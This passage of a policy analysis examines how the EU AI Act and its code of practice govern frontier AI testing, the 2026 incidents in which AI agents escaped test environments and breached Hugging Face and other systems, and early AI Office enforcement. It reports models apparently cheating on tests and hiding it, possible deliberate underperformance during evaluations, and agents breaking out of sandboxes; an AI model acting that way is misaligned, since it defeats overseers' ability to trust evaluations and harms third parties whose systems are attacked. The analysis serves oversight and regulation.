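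- A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run activities such as research or product development are responsible for the risks those activities create.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and has no responsibility for those activities.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the board that the company's procedures are adequate.

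On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret this commitment. It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, and compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with implementation priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1 only.

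A checklist suits this measure fairly well, because it is easy to check whether the chief risk officer also runs product development. But an organisation chart does not show whether that officer has ever delayed a release, and a company could pass the check even if its staff were afraid to object. The other two measures come closer to addressing these problems. They cover money, staff, access to information and a "healthy risk culture", for which the code gives examples such as anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

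Researchers are also turning evaluations into scores that officials can read quickly. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, convert test results into bands from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent") and relate them to EU requirements. To avoid oversimplifying, they report eight areas separately, attach uncertainty estimates, and check whether models were previously exposed to the questions. They write that their framework still needs testing in practice and does not replace a legal assessment.

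Their choice of tests is less cautious. The main test of mathematical reasoning is GSM8K, a set of school word problems that leading models solve easily. If a model takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases, its safety score drops to 0. In 43 runs, nine unsafe runs would trigger the penalty and eight would not. The two results do not differ meaningfully in safety, though a regulator might find the cutoff convenient.

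Checklists can also make people investigate. Bean and colleagues attached a checklist to each of their eight recommendations on benchmarks. One item is to assess how format rules affect a model's performance, which nobody can honestly tick without running an experiment, whereas an item such as "a risk committee exists" needs only a document.

### What a passed test leaves open

Suppose a model reaches the company's tier for cyberattacks if it can break into a particular simulated network without help. The new model fails all 20 attempts, so the company records a pass and concludes that the model has not reached the tier.

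This may well be right, but the same result could have several other causes:

| What else could explain the pass | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model succeeds occasionally and was unlucky | Many more runs, with an upper limit on the likely success rate |
| The setup was too weak, or safeguards were still on | The same result with an attacker's tools and time, on the version with the fewest safeguards |
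| The test was faulty | Proof that a skilled person can complete it in the same environment, and failed transcripts that contain no technical errors |
| The model noticed the test and held back | No jump in performance after training on similar tasks, and no sign of holding back in its internal activity |
| The network does not resemble those that attackers would face | Failure on other networks, including ones designed by people who know real targets |
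| The company reported its most convenient result | A test plan written in advance and a log of every version and run |
| The model on sale has changed since the test | A new test of the current version with its current tools |

A model with a 5% chance of breaking in on each attempt will fail all 20 runs by chance about 36% of the time. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts with that model would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Twenty failures can rule out only success rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The company could cheaply reduce this uncertainty with a few hundred more runs.

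Testing with better tools and more time costs more and has no obvious stopping point. A sensible check is whether performance is still improving as testers add effort. If the model gets halfway through the network with one day of computing time and three quarters of the way with two, the company has little reason to be confident about what a determined attacker could do with ten.

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest explanation to rule out. Training the model on similar tasks might reveal hidden ability, but the model could underperform during that training too, and tools for reading its internal activity are still unreliable. The company can use several kinds of evidence to show that deliberate underperformance is less likely, but it probably cannot exclude it.

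When passing a test requires a high score, as in a test for fairness, a model may pass because it saw the answers during training or because it cheated. Questions written after training ended would help with the first problem. Cheating appears to be common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five advanced models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most did not disclose it when asked, so testers have to read the transcripts.

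### The case for the code's approach

The best argument for the code is that any test its drafters had named in July 2025 would probably be out of date by now. If they had required a simulation like AISI's small network, a model might have beaten it within nine months, and much harder networks would have followed by December 2026. The chairs suggested reviewing the code about every two years, but a provider that must use state-of-the-art methods has to replace an outdated test without waiting for that review.

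The code also requires the company to explain why its tests were adequate and when its conclusion would no longer hold, which gives the AI Office specific claims to challenge. An official who doubts that the 20 failed runs are enough can ask why there were only 20, without first having to establish the correct number for the whole industry.

The drafters combined broad goals with minimum requirements that are easy to check, such as random samples, measurable tiers and outside evaluators, which fits the lesson from New York. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

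The measures were not entirely new to the companies either. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's third draft with leading companies' public documents and collects passages relevant to the draft's measures. This overlap makes it harder for a provider to argue that the duties are impossible to meet. A commitment in a public document is only weak evidence of what a company's staff do, but the code lets the AI Office ask for the results.

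All this depends on officials being able to tell whether a justification is sound or just well written, which is one reason the chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. It would also help if officials could compare companies, but this is difficult at present. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. A common reporting format would make it easier for the AI Office to see which company had tested least, and it would fit the code's approach because each company could still choose its own tests.

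## Pressure to loosen the rules and the dispute over unreleased models, 2025 to 2026

On 3 July 2025, a week before the final code of practice came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's high-risk rules and its duties on providers of general-purpose AI models for two years. The duties on model providers were due to start a month later.

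In 2022 companies argued that developers should have no such duties. By 2025 most were asking for later dates or fewer requirements, but a long delay has the same effect as an exemption while it lasts. Under the executives' plan, no provider would have had specific duties for its models until August 2027.

### The newer case for lighter rules

The executives' best argument was that companies can't prepare for rules that nobody has finished writing. In July 2025 the code was late and most of the technical standards did not exist. Large companies can pay lawyers to guess what the rules will mean, but small ones often can't. In September 2026 the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) found that many of the issues most important to providers were still unclear.

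This is a good argument for delaying the high-risk rules, which depend on the missing standards. It is a weaker argument for delaying the duties on general-purpose models, because the code was ready about three weeks before those duties began, and providers then had a year before the Commission could fine anyone. Models already on the market got until August 2027 to comply, according to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a Commission announcement reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles. Mistral had asked for the pause but still signed the code.

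Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He expected the code to slow the release of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

Meta was partly right that the code goes beyond the Act. The code usually requires outside testers, for example, which Article 55 does not. Because the code is voluntary, Meta was entitled to reject it, but it must still show the AI Office another way of meeting its duties. Since the Act specifies so little about how to do that, refusing the code may well leave Meta with more legal uncertainty than signing it would have.

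xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It objected that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were overreach. This did not release xAI from the copyright duty, which is in the Act itself. Its signature also weakens the claim that the evaluation rules are unworkable, because a company that disliked much of the law was willing to accept them.

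Most large developers signed the whole code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

The US government opposed the EU's approach more broadly. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In July 2026, after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

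The complaint behind the threats is reasonable. Most developers of the largest models are American, so the EU's rules mainly burden companies whose home government had no vote on them. The usual answer is that the duties apply to any provider that sells in the EU, including Mistral. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also argued that good regulation creates the trust innovation depends on. That is plausible, but she offered no evidence that the AI Act has had this effect.

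In July 2026 more than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that restricting open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would concentrate AI in too few hands, according to *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026). If only companies with closed models can afford to comply with the rules, a small firm has no open-weight model to switch to when one of those companies raises its prices.

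The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, because nobody can recall the copies of an open model once it is released. That reason is convincing for a model that could help with a serious attack, but less convincing for an open model that crosses the computation threshold yet is well behind the best closed models, because keeping it off the market would protect hardly anyone.

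CERRE (2025) also doubted that the threshold would remain a good measure of risk, and argued that much of the risk from AI agents depends on how people deploy them. This updates the argument that the law should regulate uses, which is stronger for agents than it was for chatbots. An agent with access to a company's payment system can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window.

But the argument depends on the developer and the deployer being different companies, and in the incident that tested the Act in the summer of 2026, one company was both.

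That September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called instead for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk supported the idea, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. It became harder to argue that safety duties were premature when the people running the laboratories thought development was moving too fast. They were not endorsing the AI Act, however, since a company can want a common slowdown and still oppose a particular rule.

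### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus, the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, gave the executives part of what they had asked for:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers of new general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same duties for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
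| High-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Providers of high-risk systems got 16 more months to comply for listed uses and 12 more for regulated products, while providers of general-purpose AI models got no extra time. The difference makes sense if the main reason for the delay was that the standards for high-risk systems weren't ready, because model providers already had the code of practice.

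The delay benefits the small firm with the CV-screening software, but job applicants have to wait longer for the Act's protection. If the software ranks women lower before December 2027, an applicant has to rely on older anti-discrimination laws.

The European Commission also listed several smaller simplifications. Companies somewhat larger than small and medium-sized ones could use simpler documentation, and providers would no longer have to follow a uniform plan for monitoring products after sale. Oversight of systems built on general-purpose AI models would move to the AI Office. This would give the Office more power over large developers, so the amendment did not only loosen the rules.

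None of this settled whether a developer has duties before its model is on the market, and events that same month made the question urgent.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a serious breach of its systems by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI announced that agents running on its models were responsible. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' cybersecurity abilities internally when the agents left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems.

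OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Andrš (2026) starts from this sentence in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and asks whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

Anthropic had similar incidents, and in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

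These incidents do not fit the usual picture of a value chain, since the unreleased model had no customers and no downstream company could have made it safer. The argument that risk depends on use doesn't help OpenAI here, because OpenAI was the only user. But this also makes the Act harder to apply, as most of its duties apply to products that someone supplies.

### What the Act excludes

Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. For AI systems, it also applies to providers that put a system into service, which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. Article 2 has no equivalent wording for models.

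Three provisions then exclude research:

- Under Article 3, the definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
- Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system is on the market or in service. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.
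- Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to models and systems that someone developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

Lawmakers explained in recital 97 that if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

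The exception for internal processes is narrower than it may sound, because a model must meet both conditions to stay outside the Act, as the law firm Weil explains. A model that an insurer develops to summarise the minutes of its own meetings probably qualifies. If the insurer also uses it to decide which customers' claims to investigate, the model affects people's rights and no longer qualifies. The Commission's guidance takes the same approach. Its examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include such internal uses.

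### The case that testing is out of scope

Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that several lawyers think the research exclusion puts tests like OpenAI's beyond the Act's reach. They argue that a provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available there for the first time. A model still in testing has not been placed on the market, so nobody yet has duties for it. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, combines these definitions in the same way and concludes that they leave a gap, which it blames on lawmakers having a finished, static model in mind.

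Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. Gori described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment someone supplies a product, but a model that breaks out of a test reaches the outside world without anyone supplying it.

There are also good reasons to protect research. Developers have to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and the most useful tests often involve switching off its safeguards. If the full set of duties applied to every prototype, a company might run fewer tests or avoid the ones most likely to go wrong. A university would face the same burden even if it never planned to release a model.

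That is a reason not to regulate every experiment like a finished product, but it doesn't justify freeing companies from any duty to contain dangerous tests. A law could let researchers choose their experiments and still require them to isolate a model that might attack other people's computers.

### The case that unreleased models may be covered

Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is outside the AI Act's scope just because it stays in-house. She thinks this is especially important as companies use AI to develop the next generation of AI, since a laboratory may use its most capable model for months before anyone outside sees it.

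*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in 2026, starts with a broad reading of "placing on the market". The Act's definition depends on supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives its staff a model to make its business more efficient might meet that definition. Pistillo acknowledges that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase. The reading would also nearly erase the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, which lawmakers presumably intended to keep.

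Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive:

1. A model needs software, tools and permissions to do useful work, so a company that uses a model internally will usually have built it into a system.
2. Under Article 3, supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU counts as putting it into service.
3. Under recital 97, the model inside that system should then count as placed on the market.
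4. The duties on model providers therefore apply, even if the company never sells the model.

Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model access to the company's code and lets 200 engineers in Paris use it every day. The developer has then put a system into service for its own use in the EU. It would be odd if the Act covered a simple internal hiring tool in the same office but not this far more capable model.

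The exclusion for scientific research probably doesn't change this. Lawmakers exempted only models and systems developed solely for scientific research, which they distinguished from research aimed at a product. A company that uses a model to help build its next commercial product has another purpose. But Pistillo treats the meaning of "scientific" as an open question, and a company could argue that basic work on machine learning is science even if it later makes money.

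Step 3 and the sentence about models with systemic risk are the argument's two weak points. Both come only from a recital, which cannot override an article. Article 3 already defines placing on the market, so a company could object that the recital adds to the definition rather than explaining it.

Step 2 requires use in the EU. If only staff in San Francisco use the model, it is not obvious that the company has put anything into service in the EU. Another part of Article 2 covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but it does not mention models.

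### The Commission's lifecycle argument

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models have duties from the start of the main training run, which may be many months before release, until they retire the model.

Several parts of the Act support this. For example, the duty to notify the Commission about a model above the computation threshold can arise before training ends. Lawmakers also wrote in a recital that providers should evaluate models with systemic risk "in particular prior to" placing them on the market. A duty that started only on the day of release would come too late for such early notification or evaluation.

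The lifecycle argument works well for a model that the company later sells, because the AI Office can then ask how the company evaluated and secured it beforehand. The argument is weaker for a model that never reaches the market, because the company may never become that model's provider. The argument also leaves unclear what the Office can do during the months when nobody knows whether the company will release the model.

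### Was the incident reportable?

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the July incident, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. In their title and subtitle, they expect the Act to require such reports only "if we're lucky".

Both conclusions could be right, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. Article 2(8) excludes tests done before a model is on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, that exclusion did not cover OpenAI's test of it, even though the other model was unreleased. If all the models in a later incident were unreleased, the company could argue that it had no duty to report anything.

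The incident must also have caused one of the harms listed in the Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes. The definition refers to an AI *system*, which an agent clearly is.

A break-in does not automatically meet that definition. If the agents exposed personal data, they may have caused a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. If they only read some technical files and the company closed the hole the same day, a serious harm would be much harder to identify. An agent could therefore show an alarming ability to attack other companies without causing a reportable incident.

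The code of practice is better suited to such cases. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the safety chapter. But if the Act doesn't cover the model, the code can't create a statutory duty to report the breach.

Regulators learned of the Hugging Face incident despite the uncertainty, because OpenAI informed the AI Office. Earlier, in May 2026, OpenAI's models had left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required for that incident. Voluntary disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for a clear duty to report, especially when the victim has not already made the incident public.

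### Which reading the text supports

The text supports neither a blanket exclusion for unreleased models nor the Commission's broad claim about the whole lifecycle. The answer depends on what the company has done with the model:

| Situation | Is the model covered? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model is on the EU market and the company tests it again | Yes | Whether the resulting harm is serious enough to report |
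| The company is testing the model and later releases it in the EU | Yes, at least after release | What the AI Office can require before release |
| Staff in the EU already use the unreleased model for their work | Probably | Whether recital 97 can extend the definition |
| The company only tests the model and never uses or releases it | Probably not | Whether the test took place in real-world conditions |
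| Staff use the unreleased model only outside the EU | Probably not | Whether effects inside the EU are enough |

Pistillo's reading is better than the narrow one for a model in regular use. Article 2(8) excludes activity before a system goes into service, so it gives little protection once hundreds of employees rely on the system every day. Excluding such a model would also defeat much of the purpose of the systemic-risk rules, which are supposed to cover loss of control.

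The lawyers who see a gap have the better argument about models used only in tests. Two articles exclude such models, and a general statement in a recital is probably not enough to bring them back under the Act. The exception for real-world testing may not bring them back either. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and a model that escapes from a closed test was not in such a trial. A company that deliberately gave its agents access to the live internet would have a weaker defence.

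It is unclear which rules applied to the internal-only model in the Hugging Face incident, regardless of how they applied to GPT-5.6 Sol. "Research model" might mean that OpenAI was only experimenting with it, or that its researchers were already using it for their work. The AI Office would need to know which was the case, and where they used it, before it could say with much confidence which rules applied.

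### What a court or an amendment would have to settle

A court would have to decide whether recital 97 can make an internal model count as placed on the market. It would also have to decide when testing ends and use begins, because companies often do both at once, for example by giving staff an early version and recording what goes wrong. Finally, it would have to decide whether a system running on American servers is in use in the EU when an engineer in Dublin logs in.

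The EU courts would probably rule on these questions only if a company challenged a Commission decision, which could take years. Lawmakers have only just finished amending the Act, but they could act sooner by extending Article 2 to models that a provider puts into service for its own use. That would remove the need to rely on a recital, but it would still not cover a model being tested for the first time.

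To cover that as well, they could impose a few duties on developers who train any model above the computation threshold. A developer might have to secure its test environment and report any escape, but not write customer documentation, since an unreleased model has no customers. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that he wanted clearer rules to discourage irresponsible conduct, not a ban on research. A short list of duties would fit that aim and leave most academic work unaffected.

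California's SB 53 already requires large developers of frontier models to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using those models internally, as Pistillo notes. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, so they would find it hard to argue that a similar duty in Europe was impossible to meet.

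## The first enforcement, August to December 2026

The Commission gained the power to compel answers from providers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, 17 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems. By 6 December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each answered two requests. It had not announced any model tests, formal proceedings or fines. Judging by the public record, officials have so far examined what companies write about their models, though companies could not have answered some of the questions with a standard document.

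### From questions to withdrawal

Before August, the AI Office depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The US radio station KFGO reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access in May 2026, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. According to The Decoder, officials had not yet decided which EU bodies would use OpenAI's offer.

Four articles of the Act now give the Commission powers of its own. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three of them as steps of increasing severity, with fines to back them up:

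| Article | What the Commission can do | Use made public by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information | Requests since 24 August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts | None |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a provider | None |

Under Article 91 the Commission can ask for technical documentation, training summaries and reports on a model. It can fine a company that does not answer or gives incomplete or misleading information.

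Article 92 applies when that information is not enough, or when the Scientific Panel sends a formal alert about a systemic risk. The Commission would therefore normally ask for documents before it tests anything, so the first months predictably produced mostly paperwork.

Before demanding access or measures, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases this way. Suppose a developer promised to run all its cyberattack tests on offline machines and to let an outsider check them every month. That could make people safer within weeks, and an official could tell whether the developer had kept its promise. A promise to strengthen its safety culture would be worth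 little, because an official would struggle to tell whether it had been kept.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €40 million could in theory be fined more than a third of it. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

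The European Commission needs time to impose a fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the Commission's file. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

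In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it sees a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

### What evaluators can ask to see

The same regulation, in force since 10 August, is the best evidence that the Commission at least prepared to examine models. When the Commission demands access, its decision must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline. The access may include the model's weights (its parameters), source code and hosting infrastructure, and may match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees.

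This is far more than New York's auditors could demand, and it addresses several of the reasons a passed test can mislead. With the weights, evaluators can train the model further to draw out abilities that a quick test misses. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running, which may help evaluators tell whether the model has detected that it is being tested.

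It can also set minimum speeds. If a simulated cyberattack takes five hours, 300 runs would take about two months one after another, but only 30 hours with 50 running at a time. A provider that allowed only one run at a time could limit the Commission to a handful of attempts without refusing access.

The Commission may also require the provider to stop logging what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A provider that could read the test questions might train the next version of its model on them, perhaps by accident, which would make them a poor test of that version.

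Without logs, a provider would find it harder to notice if somebody misused the access or copied the weights, which could be worth billions and would be dangerous if malicious people obtained them. To address this, the regulation requires experts to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. Those protocols might not stop a capable intruder, so a provider could reasonably ask for the most sensitive work to take place on its own premises.

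The regulation does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. The Commission has so far avoided writing the kind of narrow official test that Gebru and colleagues warned about, but as a result nobody can yet tell how thorough an evaluation would be.

### Who would do the testing

The Commission can hire independent experts to evaluate a model. It can choose them through an open call or ordinary public procurement, or directly from the Scientific Panel. The company being evaluated does not choose the expert, which removes the main weakness of the New York audits.

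To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission has to consider:

- any owners, managers, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission

Nothing on this list automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban would probably exclude many of the people who know the most about testing advanced models, since they have often worked for or with the companies that make them. But the list leaves much to the Commission's judgement. The Commission might accept somebody whose contract with OpenAI ended 13 months ago, or somebody who hopes to win one next year.

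Providers can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This high bar makes it hard for a company to delay a test by challenging every candidate.

### The record so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, who founded a firm that represents providers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

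More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name them. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

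- how they protect their models and the buildings that house them, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model once it is public

The second topic is the most useful for telling real evaluation from checkbox compliance. A company can prove it hired an evaluator by sending a contract, but to explain what it did with the evaluator's advice, it has to name something it changed or give a reason for changing nothing.

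More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said these were developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Checking for missing paperwork was fair here because the legal duty is to publish a document. The next step would be to check whether the summaries are accurate.

In September the Commission received an incident report after OpenAI's agents took over a German website. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said officials were looking into it and remained "in very close contact with the company", according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*. This was some progress, since OpenAI had not filed the required report after the RubyGems incident in May.

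The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's cyberattacks became public on 9 October, when dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported them. According to Constantin, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Also on 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had included the question of whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

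The Commission then asked a second round of questions, which Uuk described on 24 November. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. No existing template covers that question, so the companies probably had to write something new.

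At a briefing on 25 November, Regnier confirmed that each company had received two requests and answered both, the second the day before. He declined to say how many incidents the companies had reported, according to the Taiwanese report *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (Yam News, 2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says these could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

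If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to deal with the research exclusion. Yam News quoted an unnamed official as saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face's EU customers would provide the connection to that market. This position is narrower than the Commission's claim that duties run from the start of training, and it would be easier to defend in court.

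The dates are also a problem, because the companies disclosed the breaches in July, before the Commission's power to fine began, and could argue that it cannot punish what happened then. Its case would be stronger if it found that a company's risk assessment was still inadequate in the autumn. The second round of questions, about what the companies had changed, would help establish this.

### The Commission's case for talking first

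A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials were already talking to both companies before the enforcement powers began. Virkkunen said in August that some providers had not received a request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them for months.

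There are good reasons for this. In the days after a breach, officials mainly need technical facts, and engineers will probably talk more freely on a call than in a letter that lawyers have checked for anything that could lead to a fine. Companies can also fairly expect some patience while everyone works out what the rules require. And if the Commission rushed its first case and lost it in court over the research exclusion, other providers would have less reason to cooperate.

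The EU's experience with online platforms also supports a gradual start. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months. Christoph notes that none of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year, but thinks platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission ask questions and publish preliminary findings. Four months without a fine under the AI Act is therefore only weak evidence that the Act is poorly enforced.

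But the platforms were responding to public proceedings. Private talks do not have that effect, and the companies in closest contact with the Commission may leave the shortest formal record. Dialogue also failed with OpenAI and Anthropic, because the documents they volunteered were inadequate.

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups, including SaferAI, urged the Commission to use its powers early. SaferAI's Chloé Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The six months end in February 2027. The Digital SME Alliance described Europe's initial response to the Hugging Face breach as "silence".

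Talking first seems reasonable as long as formal questions follow quickly when the answers are poor. Here, the formal questions came more than two months after the Commission could first require answers.

### Checking what providers declare

In November, critics argued in an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the EU's national governments, that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories included the policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify providers' claims. They also asked the EU to support an international Technology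 Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

They were right about the declarations. A provider reports its own training computation and number of incidents and, under the code, sets its own risk tiers and chooses its tests and outside evaluators. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed an incident, so a company can answer the Commission's question honestly and still give the wrong number.

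Verifying a claim does not always require testing the model. Suppose a provider declares that it trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Its cloud contract shows that it rented 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips could have done:

10,000 × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

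That is more than three times what the provider declared. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or a second model, but the provider would have to give it. An official who compares a declaration with a cloud contract is still reading documents, but could catch a false statement that a check for completeness would miss.

Evaluation results are harder to verify from documents. The Commission can ask for transcripts of failed attempts, but somebody has to run the model to find out whether it would succeed with better tools.

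The evidence does not support the signatories' demand that the Commission use every enforcement power they listed. The Commission already has those powers, but it would be hard to justify withdrawing a model before anyone had evaluated it. The signatories' argument for an evaluation is strong, because the Commission has judged voluntary documents from two companies insufficient and has needed a second round of questions. If the latest replies still leave it unable to tell whether the companies complied, Article 92 provides for an evaluation.

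### Too few people

A Commission official told Soares that in July the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Touzet put the number working on enforcement at about 35. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people in the evaluation unit. Whichever count is right, it is far below the 100 people the code's chairs wanted for the safety unit alone.

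The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was expanding, but Soares notes that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Meanwhile, the amended Act has given the Office more AI systems to supervise. According to Christoph, Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose AI models.

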